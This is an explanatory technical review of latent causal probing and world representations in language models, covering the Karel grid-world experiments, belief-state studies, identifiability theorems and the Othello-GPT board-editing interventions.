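Suppose a language model has learned nothing about the actions, and its hidden states encode only the direction the robot faced at the start. After one random action, the robot still faces that direction in 60% of cases under the true dynamics. Under the adversarial dynamics, the best guess is either a left turn or a right turn, each correct only 40% of the time, so the probe's accuracy would be 20 points lower. After two actions, the best guess is correct 44% of the time under the true dynamics and 36% under the adversarial ones. The mediated accuracy is positive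 in both cases, even though the model has learned nothing about the actions.

Both conditions fail in this example. If a model trained on the adversarial dynamics had learned equally little, acc(M′, M′) and acc(M, M′) would both be 40% after one action, while acc(M, M) and acc(M′, M) would both be 60%. The cycle C avoids this problem because it still has two turns, one move and two marker actions. If the adversarial dynamics had not changed the marker actions, they would have been the reversed cycle C⁻¹.

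The flip dynamics did not have this problem, because exchanging left and right is a swap. But the probing data undermined both baselines. Jin and Rinard put the true final grids in the language model's prompt and had it write its own programs, so its hidden states depended on the true dynamics through both training and the prompt.

A language model that only copied the robot's final position from the prompt would give a probe for the true dynamics an advantage without learning what any action does. In the extended SCM, the hidden states carried part of the effect along all three paths, so comparing the two probes couldn't isolate the path through training.

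The renaming argument doesn't apply to the model's own programs. The model generated their actions to reach the true final grid, so the actions weren't random.

To fix this, Jin and Rinard sample the programs at random and replace the final grid in each prompt with a copy of the starting grid. Neither the programs nor the prompts then depend on the dynamics, so switching from M to M′ changes only the labels, and the true dynamics can affect the hidden states only through the language model's training. However, the prompts are usually misleading, since most random programs do change the grid. That could lower the probe's accuracy under any dynamics and make a real effect harder to detect.

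### What a positive effect leaves open

Jin and Rinard interpret a positive NIE as showing that the language model has learned latent concepts, because some of the effect of the dynamics passes through its hidden states. This doesn't imply that the hidden states contain the robot's position or direction ready-made.

For example, a model might store the robot's starting direction and the number of right turns minus left turns, but never combine the two. An MLP probe could easily combine them. Under the cycle C, that count would be much less useful, because "move" now turns the robot and "turnLeft" doesn't. The probe for the true dynamics would therefore do better, and the mediated accuracy would be positive, even though the model never computed the robot's current direction. The model would still have learned something about the dynamics that a plain transcript doesn't contain, which is that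 "turnLeft" and "turnRight" cancel out.

A less impressive possibility is that the model just keeps a more reliable record of turns than of moves. The robot's true direction depends on the tokens "turnLeft" and "turnRight", while its direction under C depends on "turnRight" and "move". A probe could therefore recover the true direction more accurately even if the model kept no running count. The calculation with q and d doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a record is equally good for all purposes. Swapping "turnLeft" with "turnRight" would be a stricter test of this, since direction would depend on the same two tokens as in the true dynamics, but the weakness of that baseline is that it is so close to the true dynamics.

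A positive NIE also does not imply that the language model uses the information to choose its next token, since the definition of acc(A, B) does not involve the model's predictions. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues use the term "causal probing" for experiments that edit hidden states and observe the output. Latent causal probing changes only the dynamics that produce the probe's labels, and never edits a hidden state.

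## What the controlled grid-world experiment found

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin ran the mediation test on a Karel model and found positive mediated accuracy in every comparison of the main experiment. However, mediated accuracy was smallest where the probes scored highest, among the results he gave numbers for. It also disappeared when the alternative dynamics swapped only left and right, although the same swap had given a positive result in his earlier paper with Rinard.

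### How the experiment worked

The language model had the same design and size as in the earlier paper. To probe it, Jin generated random programs of one to fifteen actions, some shorter and some longer than any in the training text. Each prompt contained the starting grid twice, the second time in place of the final grid. He recorded the hidden state after each action and labelled it with the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle.

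In the earlier paper by Jin and Rinard, "position" meant the robot's offset from its starting cell, such as two cells up and one to the left. The new labels probably work the same way. An offset is easier to guess than the robot's actual cell, because a robot that hasn't moved always has an offset of zero.

For the baseline, he relabelled the same hidden states under the three-action cycle, in which "turnRight" turns the robot left, "turnLeft" moves it forward and "move" turns it right. He trained new probes on these labels. He used datasets of 500,000 samples and three kinds of probe: a linear one, an MLP with one hidden layer and a larger MLP with two. Testing each kind of probe on the four ways of pairing bound and free outcomes gave twelve comparisons.

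### Raw and mediated accuracy

All twelve mediated accuracies were above zero by the end of the language model's training. Jin gives approximate figures for four of them. Subtracting the mediated accuracy from the raw accuracy gives the probe's score under the baseline dynamics:

| Test | Probe | Raw accuracy | Mediated accuracy | Implied baseline score | Mediated share of raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
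| Deductive knowledge (depths 6–10) | Smaller MLP | 48% | 12 points | 36% | 25% |
| Deductive knowledge (depths 6–10) | Larger MLP | 51% | 15 points | 36% | 29% |
| Inductive knowledge (depths 1–5 and 11–15) | Smaller MLP | 52% | 4 points | 48% | 8% |
| Inductive knowledge (depths 1–5 and 11–15) | Larger MLP | 58% | 7 points | 51% | 12% |

The language model has higher raw accuracy but lower mediated accuracy at depths that never appeared in its training text than at depths that did.

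The last column is the share of the raw score that demonstrably comes from the model's training on the true dynamics. It is a lower bound, because the mediated accuracy is a lower bound on the necessary indirect effect (NIE). The probe's own learning accounts for at most part of the rest. Some of the rest comes from guessing, and some from information that a language model trained on other dynamics would also preserve, such as the robot's starting direction. If the hidden states contain the robot's true states, a probe can also often convert those into baseline states, which raises the baseline score and shrinks the difference.

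The raw scores are far below the 79% and 82% that the two MLPs reached in the earlier paper, but the two sets of scores are hard to compare because the new programs are random and longer, and the prompts are misleading. The two papers may also combine the three labels differently. If a probe gets each label right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the geometric mean is 80%, but it gets all three right only 51% of the time.

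### Why the unseen depths score higher

Differences in program length explain much of the contrast. Only programs with at least 12 actions contribute a state at depth 12, whereas every program contributes one at depth 1. If all 15 lengths are equally common and every state has the same chance of entering the dataset, depths 1 to 5 supply 65 of every 80 free outcomes, or 81%.

Early states are easy to guess because a probe that always answers "zero" gets the position right whenever the robot is still in its starting cell. With five equally likely actions, the chance that a program hasn't yet included a "move" is 80% after one action, 33% after five and 11% after ten. Averaged over the depths in each test, the chance is about 46% for the free outcomes and 19% for the bound ones. The chances are the same under the cycle, where "turnLeft" moves the robot. So the baseline score rises too, and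 subtracting it removes the advantage.

Jin rightly concludes that a higher raw score doesn't necessarily mean the language model is better at the task. Mediated accuracy can also be lower without the model being worse at it.

Suppose a language model represented the robot's state perfectly at every depth and also kept the starting grid. After one action, comparing the two would show whether the robot had turned left, turned right, moved or done none of these. A flexible probe could then work out the baseline state with few errors, all from blocked moves, which look like marker actions. The mediated accuracy would therefore be close to zero. After ten actions, many different programs lead to the same true state but to different baseline states, so the probe could no longer work out the baseline state from the true one. The mediated accuracy would then be large, even though the model represented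 the true state equally well at both depths.

The 4 and 7 points for inductive knowledge may therefore understate what the model has learned about the early states. Mediated accuracy at each depth would be more useful than one average over the free outcomes. It would also show whether any of the effect comes from depths 11 to 15, which make up only about a fifth of those outcomes and are the harder test of generalization.

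### What the larger probes added

The linear probe had the lowest raw and mediated accuracy in all four pairings. A researcher using only linear probes would have found the effect but underestimated it.

On deductive knowledge, adding a second hidden layer to the MLP raised accuracy by about three points under the true dynamics and not at all under the cycle. If the larger MLP were just better at following a transcript of the actions, it should have improved under the cycle too, since the cycle is no harder to follow. The extra layer seems instead to have decoded something in the hidden states that fits the true dynamics. On inductive knowledge, it added about six points under the true dynamics and three under the cycle, so some of that gain wasn't specific to the true dynamics. These figures are rounded, so a three-point difference is weak evidence.

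The larger MLP had the highest raw accuracy in every pairing, but it had the highest mediated accuracy only in the two knowledge tests. In the two bias tests, where a probe trains on one set of depths and is scored on the other, the smaller MLP's mediated accuracy was at least as high. It was clearly higher on deductive bias, where the probe trains on unseen depths and is scored on seen ones. Perhaps the larger MLP fit its training depths more closely.

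Jin argues from the results for using probing methods that can accommodate complex probes. The mediated accuracies only partly support this, because the best probe size depended on the test.

### Other baselines and probe settings

Exchanging "move" and "turnLeft" gave nearly the same mediated accuracies as the cycle. The swap result, reported in an appendix, has a stronger formal basis than the main one because the crossed condition follows from symmetry for a swap, whereas Jin asserts it for the cycle without measuring it. The similar accuracies suggest that this unmeasured assumption makes little practical difference.

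Swapping "turnLeft" and "turnRight" gave mediated accuracies that scattered around zero. Jin attributes this to the similarity of the labels, since the robot usually follows the mirror image of its true path. An MLP that could read the true state and the starting direction could do this reflection itself.

If the hidden states contained the starting direction and the current direction, each in a form that a linear probe can read, the probe should have done noticeably worse when left and right were swapped. The swap reverses the current direction if the robot has made an odd number of turns and leaves it unchanged if the number is even. To distinguish these cases, the probe would have to compute whether the two directions lie on the same axis, which is another exclusive-or. The probe didn't do noticeably worse, so the model probably doesn't store the current direction in a linear form. It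 might store how far the robot has turned since the start, which would be equally easy or hard to use for both sets of labels.

In both baselines that gave positive results, "move" turns the robot and "turnLeft" moves it forward. The positive results therefore don't rule out that the model just keeps a better record of turns than of moves. The left-right swap was a stricter test of this, and it showed no effect. The model must distinguish left from right somehow, or it couldn't write correct programs 92.4% of the time, but the mediation test didn't detect this.

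Jin repeated the cycle experiment with the earlier paper's probe settings, which used larger batches, no dropout, five times as many training steps and only 100,000 samples. All four pairings stayed positive, though deductive and inductive knowledge were slightly lower. Jin suspects that the larger batches and lack of dropout bring the probe closer to its best possible solution, which would reduce the mediated accuracy.

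### How strong the evidence is

Selective choice of baselines is an unlikely explanation for the positive results, although Jin's rule of accepting the hypothesis after one positive result makes it possible. There are five ways to permute the meanings of "move", "turnLeft" and "turnRight": three swaps and two cycles. The paper covers two swaps and one cycle. The remaining swap and cycle are mirror images of baselines it covers, and they should give similar results if the model learns mirrored grids about equally well. The three published baselines therefore represent this family fairly, and two of them are positive. Permutations that involve the marker actions remain untested.

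The paper calls the mediated accuracies "significantly positive" but gives no significance tests or error bars for them. The number of samples isn't the problem. If the probes were scored on 100,000 samples, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100,000) ≈ 0.16 percentage points

and that of a difference between two such accuracies about 0.22. Samples from the same program resemble one another, so the real error is larger, but a gap of four points would still stand out.

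Variation between training runs is a more serious concern, because the symmetry behind the baselines holds only on average over many trained models. A single model's random starting parameters might lead it to encode "turnRight" more clearly than "move", and the probes would then do better under whichever dynamics rely on "turnRight". The twelve positive results don't rule this out, because the comparisons share one language model and overlapping data. The chance of twelve heads in twelve coin tosses is 1 in 4,096, but that figure would apply here only if the comparisons were independent.

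The earlier experiments don't supply a second run either. Both papers report the same architecture, the same 2.5 billion training tokens, about 80,000 steps and a final accuracy of exactly 92.4%, so they apparently describe the same trained model. (They give different sizes for the training set, 500,000 programs and 1 million samples, so this isn't certain.)

Repeating the training would be feasible at this scale. Each model takes about eight days to train on one graphics processor, so five new models would take about forty days on one processor or eight days on five. To test the shortcut itself, one of the five could be trained with the dynamics of "move" and "turnLeft" swapped. If the theory is right, a probe for the true dynamics would score about as well on that model as a probe for the swapped dynamics scores on the original one.

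### The disagreement over left and right

The left-right swap is the same intervention that Jin and Rinard called "flip" in their earlier paper, where it lowered probe accuracy in all fifteen comparisons, by 1.4 to 5.9 points. The comparisons covered three kinds of probe and five states, from two actions before the current state to two actions after it. In the later experiment, which apparently used the same language model, the drop was about zero.

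A difference in timing can't explain this. The earlier paper's "current" state includes the action the model is about to write, while the later paper uses the state the robot has already reached. But the earlier paper also measured the state already reached, where the flip drops were 4.5 points for the linear probe, 1.9 for the smaller MLP and 1.7 for the larger one.

The final grids in the earlier prompts are a more plausible cause. The flip drops for the state after the next action nearly disappeared when Jin and Rinard used empty final grids and random programs. But they made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

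The growth of the earlier flip drops during training does not rule out such a leak. For the current state, the accuracy of the model's programs explained 87% of the variation in the linear probe's drop over the second half of training, and just over 60% for each MLP. Both learning and a leak could produce this pattern. A final grid is informative about the model's own program only if the program actually leads there, so the grids in the prompt became a better guide to the labels as the model wrote more correct programs.

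The earlier drops could also have been partly genuine. Keeping track of the robot's position helps a model choose the next action when it is writing its own program. This tracking is less useful when the model processes a random program after a prompt that suggests the grid won't change. No prompt in training combined a program with the wrong final grid, and the mismatch may have disrupted the model's tracking enough to hide a small effect. The probes also differed, and Jin went back to the earlier probe settings only for the cycle, so it is unclear how much those settings matter for the left-right swap.

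The leak is the best-supported explanation, but nobody has isolated it. One test would keep the random programs but fill in the final grids that the swapped dynamics would produce. If a leak caused the earlier drops, a probe for the swapped dynamics should now outperform the probe for the original dynamics.

### Replications and reception

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the experiment and no use of latent causal probing by other researchers. Jin presented the paper at COLM, a conference on language modeling, in 2024. The only later use seems to be in his doctoral thesis from September of that year, which combines the two Karel papers. There he calls the results "strong empirical evidence" that statistical models of language are latent concept learners. The evidence is good for one small transformer trained on one artificial language, but a claim about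 language models in general goes well beyond what these experiments tested.

A replication could build on the code that Jin and Rinard published for their earlier paper, which generates the training data, trains the language model and runs the probes. The later experiment doesn't seem to have its own code release, but its changes to the earlier setup are modest: longer random programs, a different grid in the prompt and new rules for the labels.

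The only outside comment is on the earlier paper. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University who wasn't involved in the work, told MIT News that the experimental design was elegant and the findings optimistic. She said programs have an advantage over natural language because researchers can directly observe and manipulate what a program means. Her praise applies at least as well to the later design, which fixes flaws in the earlier one. Jin named the simple programming language and the relatively small model as limitations, and said upcoming work would use a more general setting.

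*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies transformers and recurrent networks trained on random grid walks that must reach a fixed point after a set number of steps. The best possible prediction depends only on the walker's position relative to its target and the time left. The study compares hidden states with these quantities layer by layer but doesn't test alternative dynamics, so it doesn't replicate Jin's experiment. In the transformers, the first attention block extracted the quantities from the input, and later layers converted them into predictions. If the Karel model has similar stages, averaging its hidden states over all the layers, as Jin did, would mix the stages and could make the robot's state harder to decode.

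## Which latent variables next-token prediction rewards

A positive mediated accuracy shows that training on the true dynamics helped the probe, but not why next-token prediction should teach a model anything about a robot's position. If a latent variable makes no difference to the rest of the text, a language model can ignore it without making worse predictions. To find out which variables make a difference, researchers have built artificial worlds in which they can calculate the best possible prediction exactly.

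### What a predictor needs to keep

A summary of the text so far is a sufficient statistic if, once you have it, the text itself tells you nothing more about what comes next. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, defines this for a single token. A statistic T is sufficient if some function h turns it into the best possible prediction:

P(next token | text so far) = h(T)

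The whole text is trivially sufficient, so the interesting statistics are the short ones.

Training penalizes a model for discarding information that helps predict the next token. Suppose two histories are equally common. After one, the next token is "move" 90% of the time and "turnLeft" 10% of the time, and after the other, these percentages are swapped. A model that distinguishes the histories can achieve an average loss of 0.47 bits. A model with the same hidden state for both can do no better than give each token a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit.

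Next-token prediction doesn't penalize a model for keeping more information than it needs. Hong describes a hidden state with a second block of numbers that the output layer ignores. The predictions can be perfect whatever that block contains, so a probe may well find a variable that prediction doesn't reward.

A summary can also be sufficient for predicting the next token but not the tokens after it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit (0 or 1). If you start reading at an unknown point and see "01", the random digit comes next, followed by a 0. If you see "10", the next digit is also 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the digit after that is 0 only 25% of the time. A summary that doesn't distinguish "01" from "10" is therefore sufficient for predicting the next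 digit but not the one after it.

Next-token training can still reward a model for distinguishing latent states that predict the same next token but different later ones, because the model will soon have to predict those later tokens too. A recurrent network must preserve the distinction in its hidden state, which is all it retains about the past. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens, so it could discard the distinction and recompute it later. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis.

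In the Karel corpus, the current state, the final grid and the number of actions so far together contain all the available information about the remaining actions. A model that tracked the rival robot, which stands still for its first five actions, would have to store all five. The training loss is the same either way, but the shorter summary may be easier for a network of limited size to learn.

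### Random walks with a fixed endpoint

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* works out this idea in full for a simpler world. A walker starts at (0, 0) on an unbounded grid, takes exactly 20 steps left, right, up or down, and must finish at a fixed endpoint. All such paths are equally likely. The networks are trained on the first eight moves of these walks, without being given coordinates or the endpoint.

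The best prediction has a simple formula in the diagonal coordinates u = x + y and v = x − y. Each move changes both u and v by one, up or down, and the four moves are the four combinations. The walk is therefore two independent one-dimensional walks. If τ steps remain and u must still change by p_u − u to reach the endpoint's value p_u, then (τ + p_u − u)/2 of those steps must raise u. Every order is equally likely, so the next step raises u with probability (1 + μ)/2, where μ = (p_u − u)/τ. The same holds for v with ν = (p_v − v)/τ. Multiplying the two gives

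P(next move) = ¼ (1 + μΔu)(1 + νΔv)

where Δu and Δv are the changes that the move makes.

Suppose the endpoint is (0, 0) and the walker has gone right, right, up, right. It is at (3, 1), so u is 4 and v is 2. With 16 steps left, μ is −0.25 and ν is −0.125:

| Move | Δu | Δv | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −1 | ¼ × 1.25 × 1.125 | 35.2% |
| Down | −1 | +1 | ¼ × 1.25 × 0.875 | 27.3% |
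| Up | +1 | −1 | ¼ × 0.75 × 1.125 | 21.1% |
| Right | +1 | +1 | ¼ × 0.75 × 0.875 | 16.4% |

The order of the first four moves makes no difference. The walker's position and the time, which I will call the world state, are enough to predict the whole future as well as the full history would.

Predicting only the next move requires less information. At (0, 0), each of the four moves has a probability of 25% whether the walker has taken two steps or six. The number of steps taken affects only the moves after that. If the walker now steps right, it steps straight back with a probability of 28.0% in the first case and 29.0% in the second. This difference is so small that training gives a model very little reward for distinguishing the two cases.

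The study uses three variants of the walk:

| Variant | Endpoint | Obstacles | Numbers that fix the next-move probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looper | (0, 0) | none | 2 |
| Double endpoint | (−4, 0) or (4, 0), at random | none | 3 |
| Obstacled | (0, 0) | (±1, 0) and (±3, 0) | 3 |

With two endpoints, the prediction averages the formula over both, weighted by each endpoint's probability given the moves so far. This average no longer splits into a factor for u and a factor for v. With obstacles there is no simple formula, but a computer can count the remaining paths. The same world state is sufficient for predicting the future in all three variants, but the next-move probabilities differ.

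### A shared world state, then a prediction

The study trained 36 small transformers with one or two layers, twelve for each variant, and they predicted about as well as possible. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and an MLP, which processes each position separately.

Linear probes recovered the world state from the hidden states just after the first attention block, with an R² of 0.84 to 0.99 on states outside the probes' training data. After the MLP, the R² was 0.08 to 0.86. Fitting the regression backwards, from the world state to the hidden state, gave an R² of 0.86 to 0.99 after attention. The three numbers in the world state therefore accounted for most of the variation in vectors with at least 32 entries. This is stronger evidence than a forward probe alone can give. However, the backward regression used hidden states averaged over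 all paths to the same world state, so it shows how the model arranges the states but not how much information about the path remains in the hidden states.

The three numbers were x/t, y/t and log t, where t is the number of moves so far. The attention block produces x/t and y/t by taking a nearly uniform average of one vector per move, with the vectors for opposite moves pointing in opposite directions. For right, right, up, right, the average is 0.75 to the right and 0.25 upwards, which is (x/t, y/t). A second average, over vectors that mark each move's place in the sequence, indicates t. Sufficiency alone does not imply this form. A linear probe for x would probably do worse than one for x/t, since it would have to multiply x/t by t.

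Networks trained on the three variants shared this arrangement. The study measured their similarity with centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two networks arrange the same set of states identically apart from rotation and overall scale. After attention, the similarity between networks trained on different variants was 0.95 to 0.97, as high as between networks trained on the same variant, except for the single-layer network trained on the obstacled walk, which still scored above 0.72. That network's similarity to the looper network fell from 0.82 to 0.43 after the MLP. By the last layer, a linear probe could recover the log-probabilities of the next move almost perfectly, which is close to guaranteed because the output layer computes them linearly from the same hidden state.

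An untrained transformer would be a useful baseline for the high similarity after attention. Attention with small random weights is also roughly uniform, so it would average one random vector per move, and a linear probe could recover x/t and y/t from that average. The opposite directions are better evidence of learning, because random vectors for opposite moves wouldn't cancel out. In the trained network, "right, left" cancels out just as "up, down" does, so the network gets the same summary for both paths, which lead back to the same place.

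#### Positions with the same next move

The obstacles make it possible to test whether a network represents more than it needs to predict the next move. At (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), obstacles block both sides, so the walker can only go up or down, with equal probability. The three positions have the same next-move distribution but different futures, since only one is the endpoint. The transformers' hidden states after attention still distinguished the three positions.

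This has a simpler explanation than the idea that models keep the information needed to predict the rest of the sequence, although it fits that idea too. The attention block computes the average anyway, and the average contains the position whether or not the next move depends on it. A transformer can also recompute the position at every step rather than having to carry it forward. The study attributes the extra detail to the architecture, which makes the world state easy to compute.

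Recurrent networks can't recompute the position from earlier tokens, so they have to carry it forward. The study trained 60 of them, and all except the smallest ones trained on the obstacled walk predicted about as well as the transformers. Forward probes recovered the world state from these networks too. But in the backward regression, the world state accounted for only 48% to 79% of the variation in their hidden states, and no separate stage held mainly the world state. Optimal prediction can therefore require a variable without determining how a network encodes it.

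### When the text leaves the latent state uncertain

A walker's moves reveal exactly where it is. In most text the latent state remains uncertain, and the best summary is a probability for each possible state, called a belief state. Shai and colleagues studied belief states with hidden Markov models (HMMs), in which a latent state emits a token and then changes at random. If the current belief is a row vector η, the belief after the token x is

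η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that state i emits x and changes to state j. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. In the 0, 1, random sequence, a reader starts by giving each state a probability of ⅓. After "01", the reader is certain of the random state, and after "10", the reader gives the 0 state and the 1 state a probability of ½ each.

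A belief state is sufficient to compute the probability of any continuation. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives this probability as ηT**1**, where η is the belief state and T is the product of the matrices for the tokens in that continuation.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, a three-state hidden Markov model whose belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the 64 entries of the transformer's last hidden state reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and collapsed to a point when they shuffled which belief went with which text. But in Mess3, a linear function converts beliefs into next-token probabilities and back, so a linear probe can't distinguish a model that tracks beliefs from one that stores only the probabilities of the next token.

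Their second process distinguishes belief states from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, and many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. Distances between belief states in the transformer's representation matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, and matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of 0.31. The model had therefore kept information that helps only with predicting later tokens. However, the probe found the beliefs only when it was given the hidden states of all layers together, which also gave it more inputs to compute with. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task doesn't require a linear representation.

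#### Larger models and more natural text

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open language models that had not been trained on HMM data. They gave each model 20,000 tokens from one of 40 HMMs and fitted linear probes for the belief state near the end of the sequence. At the best layer, the R² was between 0.83 and 0.99. Their most useful control was the score a probe could get from the next-token probabilities alone. Probes on the models' activations beat this control by more where theory predicted a larger gap, and did not beat it for Mess3, where theory predicts no gap. This agreement with theory is stronger evidence that the models represent the belief state than a high R² alone.

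The models' own predictions were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B typically did about as well as a predictor that remembers only the last four or so tokens. Balcells and colleagues found that the hidden states contained better information than the output reflected, so a model doesn't necessarily make full use of a belief that can be decoded from it.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) uses text that looks like ordinary English. A language model wrote it while Jerpelea pushed the model's hidden states in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction was the latent variable. Each direction lasted about 20 tokens on average before changing to one of its two neighbours. A smaller model trained on this text represented the ideal reader's beliefs with an R² of 0.49.

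A second model, trained on text with the same eight directions but where each change could jump to any of the other seven, had an R² of 0.41 on the same documents and labels. This is close to the comparison behind Jin and Rinard's necessary indirect effect, which keeps the probe's dynamics fixed and trains the language model on different ones. By that measure, only 0.08 of the first model's 0.49 came from learning the ring. The two models were indistinguishable before the first change of direction, when the ring can't help, as theory predicts.

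### When equally good predictors must agree

If two language models make identical predictions, must they represent the same latent variables? Identifiability theorems answer this for the last hidden state. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate the standard result, which follows from the softmax formula. For any token y and a fixed reference token y₀,

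log [P(y | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = emb(x)ᵀ (unemb(y) − unemb(y₀))

Two models with identical predictions have the same left-hand side. If the hidden states have d entries, choose d tokens and put their vectors unemb(y) − unemb(y₀) side by side as the columns of a matrix L. With L′ and emb′ for the second model, this gives

Lᵀ emb(x) = L′ᵀ emb′(x)

and, if L has an inverse, emb(x) = A emb′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. A linear map therefore turns one model's hidden states into the other's. A matching condition on the hidden states, that they span all d dimensions, makes the map invertible. If a linear probe can read the robot's position from one model's last hidden state, a linear probe can then read it from the other's.

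The condition on L, known as diversity, requires more tokens than the hidden state has entries. GPT-2 easily meets it, with about 50,000 tokens and a hidden state of at most a few thousand entries. The Karel text, with five actions and a small set of grid symbols, almost certainly doesn't. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the result without this condition, in which only the part of the hidden state that affects the predictions has to match between models. With k tokens, that part has at most k − 1 dimensions. For the walkers' four moves, the limit is three, the number needed to fix the next-move probabilities. The rest of the hidden state may differ between models, even if a probe can read it.

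The theorem also requires identical predictions, which no two trained models make. Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly identical predictions aren't enough by constructing pairs of models whose predictions are arbitrarily similar, but whose hidden states no linear map comes close to relating. They also found image classifiers with similar accuracy but dissimilar representations. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations, so size may help in practice.

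#### From predictions to latent concepts

These theorems compare models with each other, not with the causes of the text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, make that connection. They assume that discrete latent concepts c generate both the context x and the next token, and that the context affects the next token only through c. Under further conditions, the last hidden state of an optimal predictor is approximately

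emb(x) ≈ A [log P(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The model's representation is a linear function of the logarithm of the belief state under certain conditions. These include a diversity condition and the requirement that the context and next token together almost determine the concepts. Any single token must also carry little information about the concepts, and the choice of which token to add to a context must barely change the belief state.

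The formula gives the hidden state from the concepts, but a probe has to recover the concepts from the hidden state. With 20 yes-or-no concepts there are over a million combinations, far more than a hidden state has entries, so A can't have an inverse in general. Liu and colleagues derive linear separability for pairs of texts that differ in one concept. In tests on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models with 27 such concepts, they found that each concept's classifier lined up with the difference between its paired texts. But they trained the classifiers on the same pairs, so almost any representation that separates the paired texts would give this result.

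Whether a variable takes a linear form also depends on which component processes it next. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded, so the MLP output allowed both linear and nonlinear forms. By the same reasoning, there are few grounds to expect a linear form in a middle layer when an MLP processes the variable next.

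### Choosing what to probe for

For the Karel model, sufficiency predicts that the robot's position is most useful to track relative to its destination, because the next action depends on that. Jin's labels probably gave the position relative to the starting cell. The two positions are the same in his probing data, because a copy of the starting grid replaced the final one. They differ on ordinary prompts, so there a probe for the position relative to the destination should do better in the later layers than a probe for the position relative to the starting cell. If it didn't, that would count against this account.

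The position should also appear in later layers than it does for the walkers. "turnLeft, move" and "move, turnLeft" lead to different cells, so averaging a Karel robot's actions can't give its position. If the last layers keep mainly the information needed to predict the next action, the position should become easier to decode over the first several layers and harder again near the output. The theorems guarantee a linear representation only for what the last layer needs, so it makes sense to use an MLP probe for the rest.

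Such predictions make a probe score more informative because they also identify variables that the model doesn't need to represent to predict the next token. The order of a walker's past moves is as easy to compute from the text as the walker's position, but it doesn't help predict the next token. Neither does the robot's path under permuted actions, which is why Jin and Rinard could use it as their baseline.

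## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Changing the dynamics behind a probe's labels tests where the probe's information came from, while activation interventions test whether the model's output depends on that information. A variable can pass either test and fail the other. In an activation intervention, researchers edit the model's hidden states and check whether its predictions change to match.

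### Two models that each pass one test

Suppose a robot on a line has three actions, "left", "right" and "wait", and the alternative dynamics swap the meanings of "right" and "wait". A language model's hidden state has one entry for the robot's position and another for the number of actions so far, but the model's output layer gives the position a weight of zero. A probe reads the true position perfectly. It can't recover the position under the alternative dynamics, because programs that lead to the same two entries can end at different positions under those dynamics. For example, a true position of 1 after four actions could come from one "right" and three "wait", which would put the robot at 3 under the alternative dynamics, or from two "right", one "left" and one "wait", which would put it at 0. The mediated accuracy is therefore positive, even though editing the position has no effect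 on the output.

Another model's hidden state contains only a transcript of the actions, in which rᵢ is 1 if action i was "right" and lᵢ is 1 if it was "left". The output layer sums rᵢ − lᵢ over all the actions, and the model outputs "left" if the sum is positive and "right" if it is negative. A probe can compute the position from the transcript under either set of rules, so the mediated accuracy is zero. Editing the hidden state can still change the output. After five "right", two "left" and three "wait", the sum is 3 and the model outputs "left". Lowering every rᵢ by 0.3 and raising every lᵢ by 0.3 reduces the sum to −3, and the model outputs "right".

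| Hidden state | Probe accuracy under changed dynamics | Output after editing the position |
|---|---|---|
| Position, which the output layer ignores | drops | stays the same |
| Transcript, which the output layer adds up | stays the same | changes to match |

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) consider the first model's problem a practical risk, because linear probes on long hidden states are flexible enough to find simple properties that the network never uses.

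### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known activation intervention is on Othello-GPT, the model behind the "black" and "mine" labels discussed earlier. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the enclosed discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games, written only as lists of the squares played. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. When they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorized games.

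For each square, a probe predicted whether it was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, little better than on an untrained network. MLP probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

To test whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues edited one square at a time:

1. They ran a partial game through the first few layers and took the hidden state at the last move.
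2. They chose a square and a new content for it, such as black instead of white.
3. They adjusted the hidden state until the probe reported the new board. The rule was x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where L is the probe's loss measured against the new board and α is the step size. This is how one trains a probe, except that the probe stays fixed and the hidden state changes.
4. They ran the next layer, edited its output in the same way, and continued to the last layer.
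5. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the new board.

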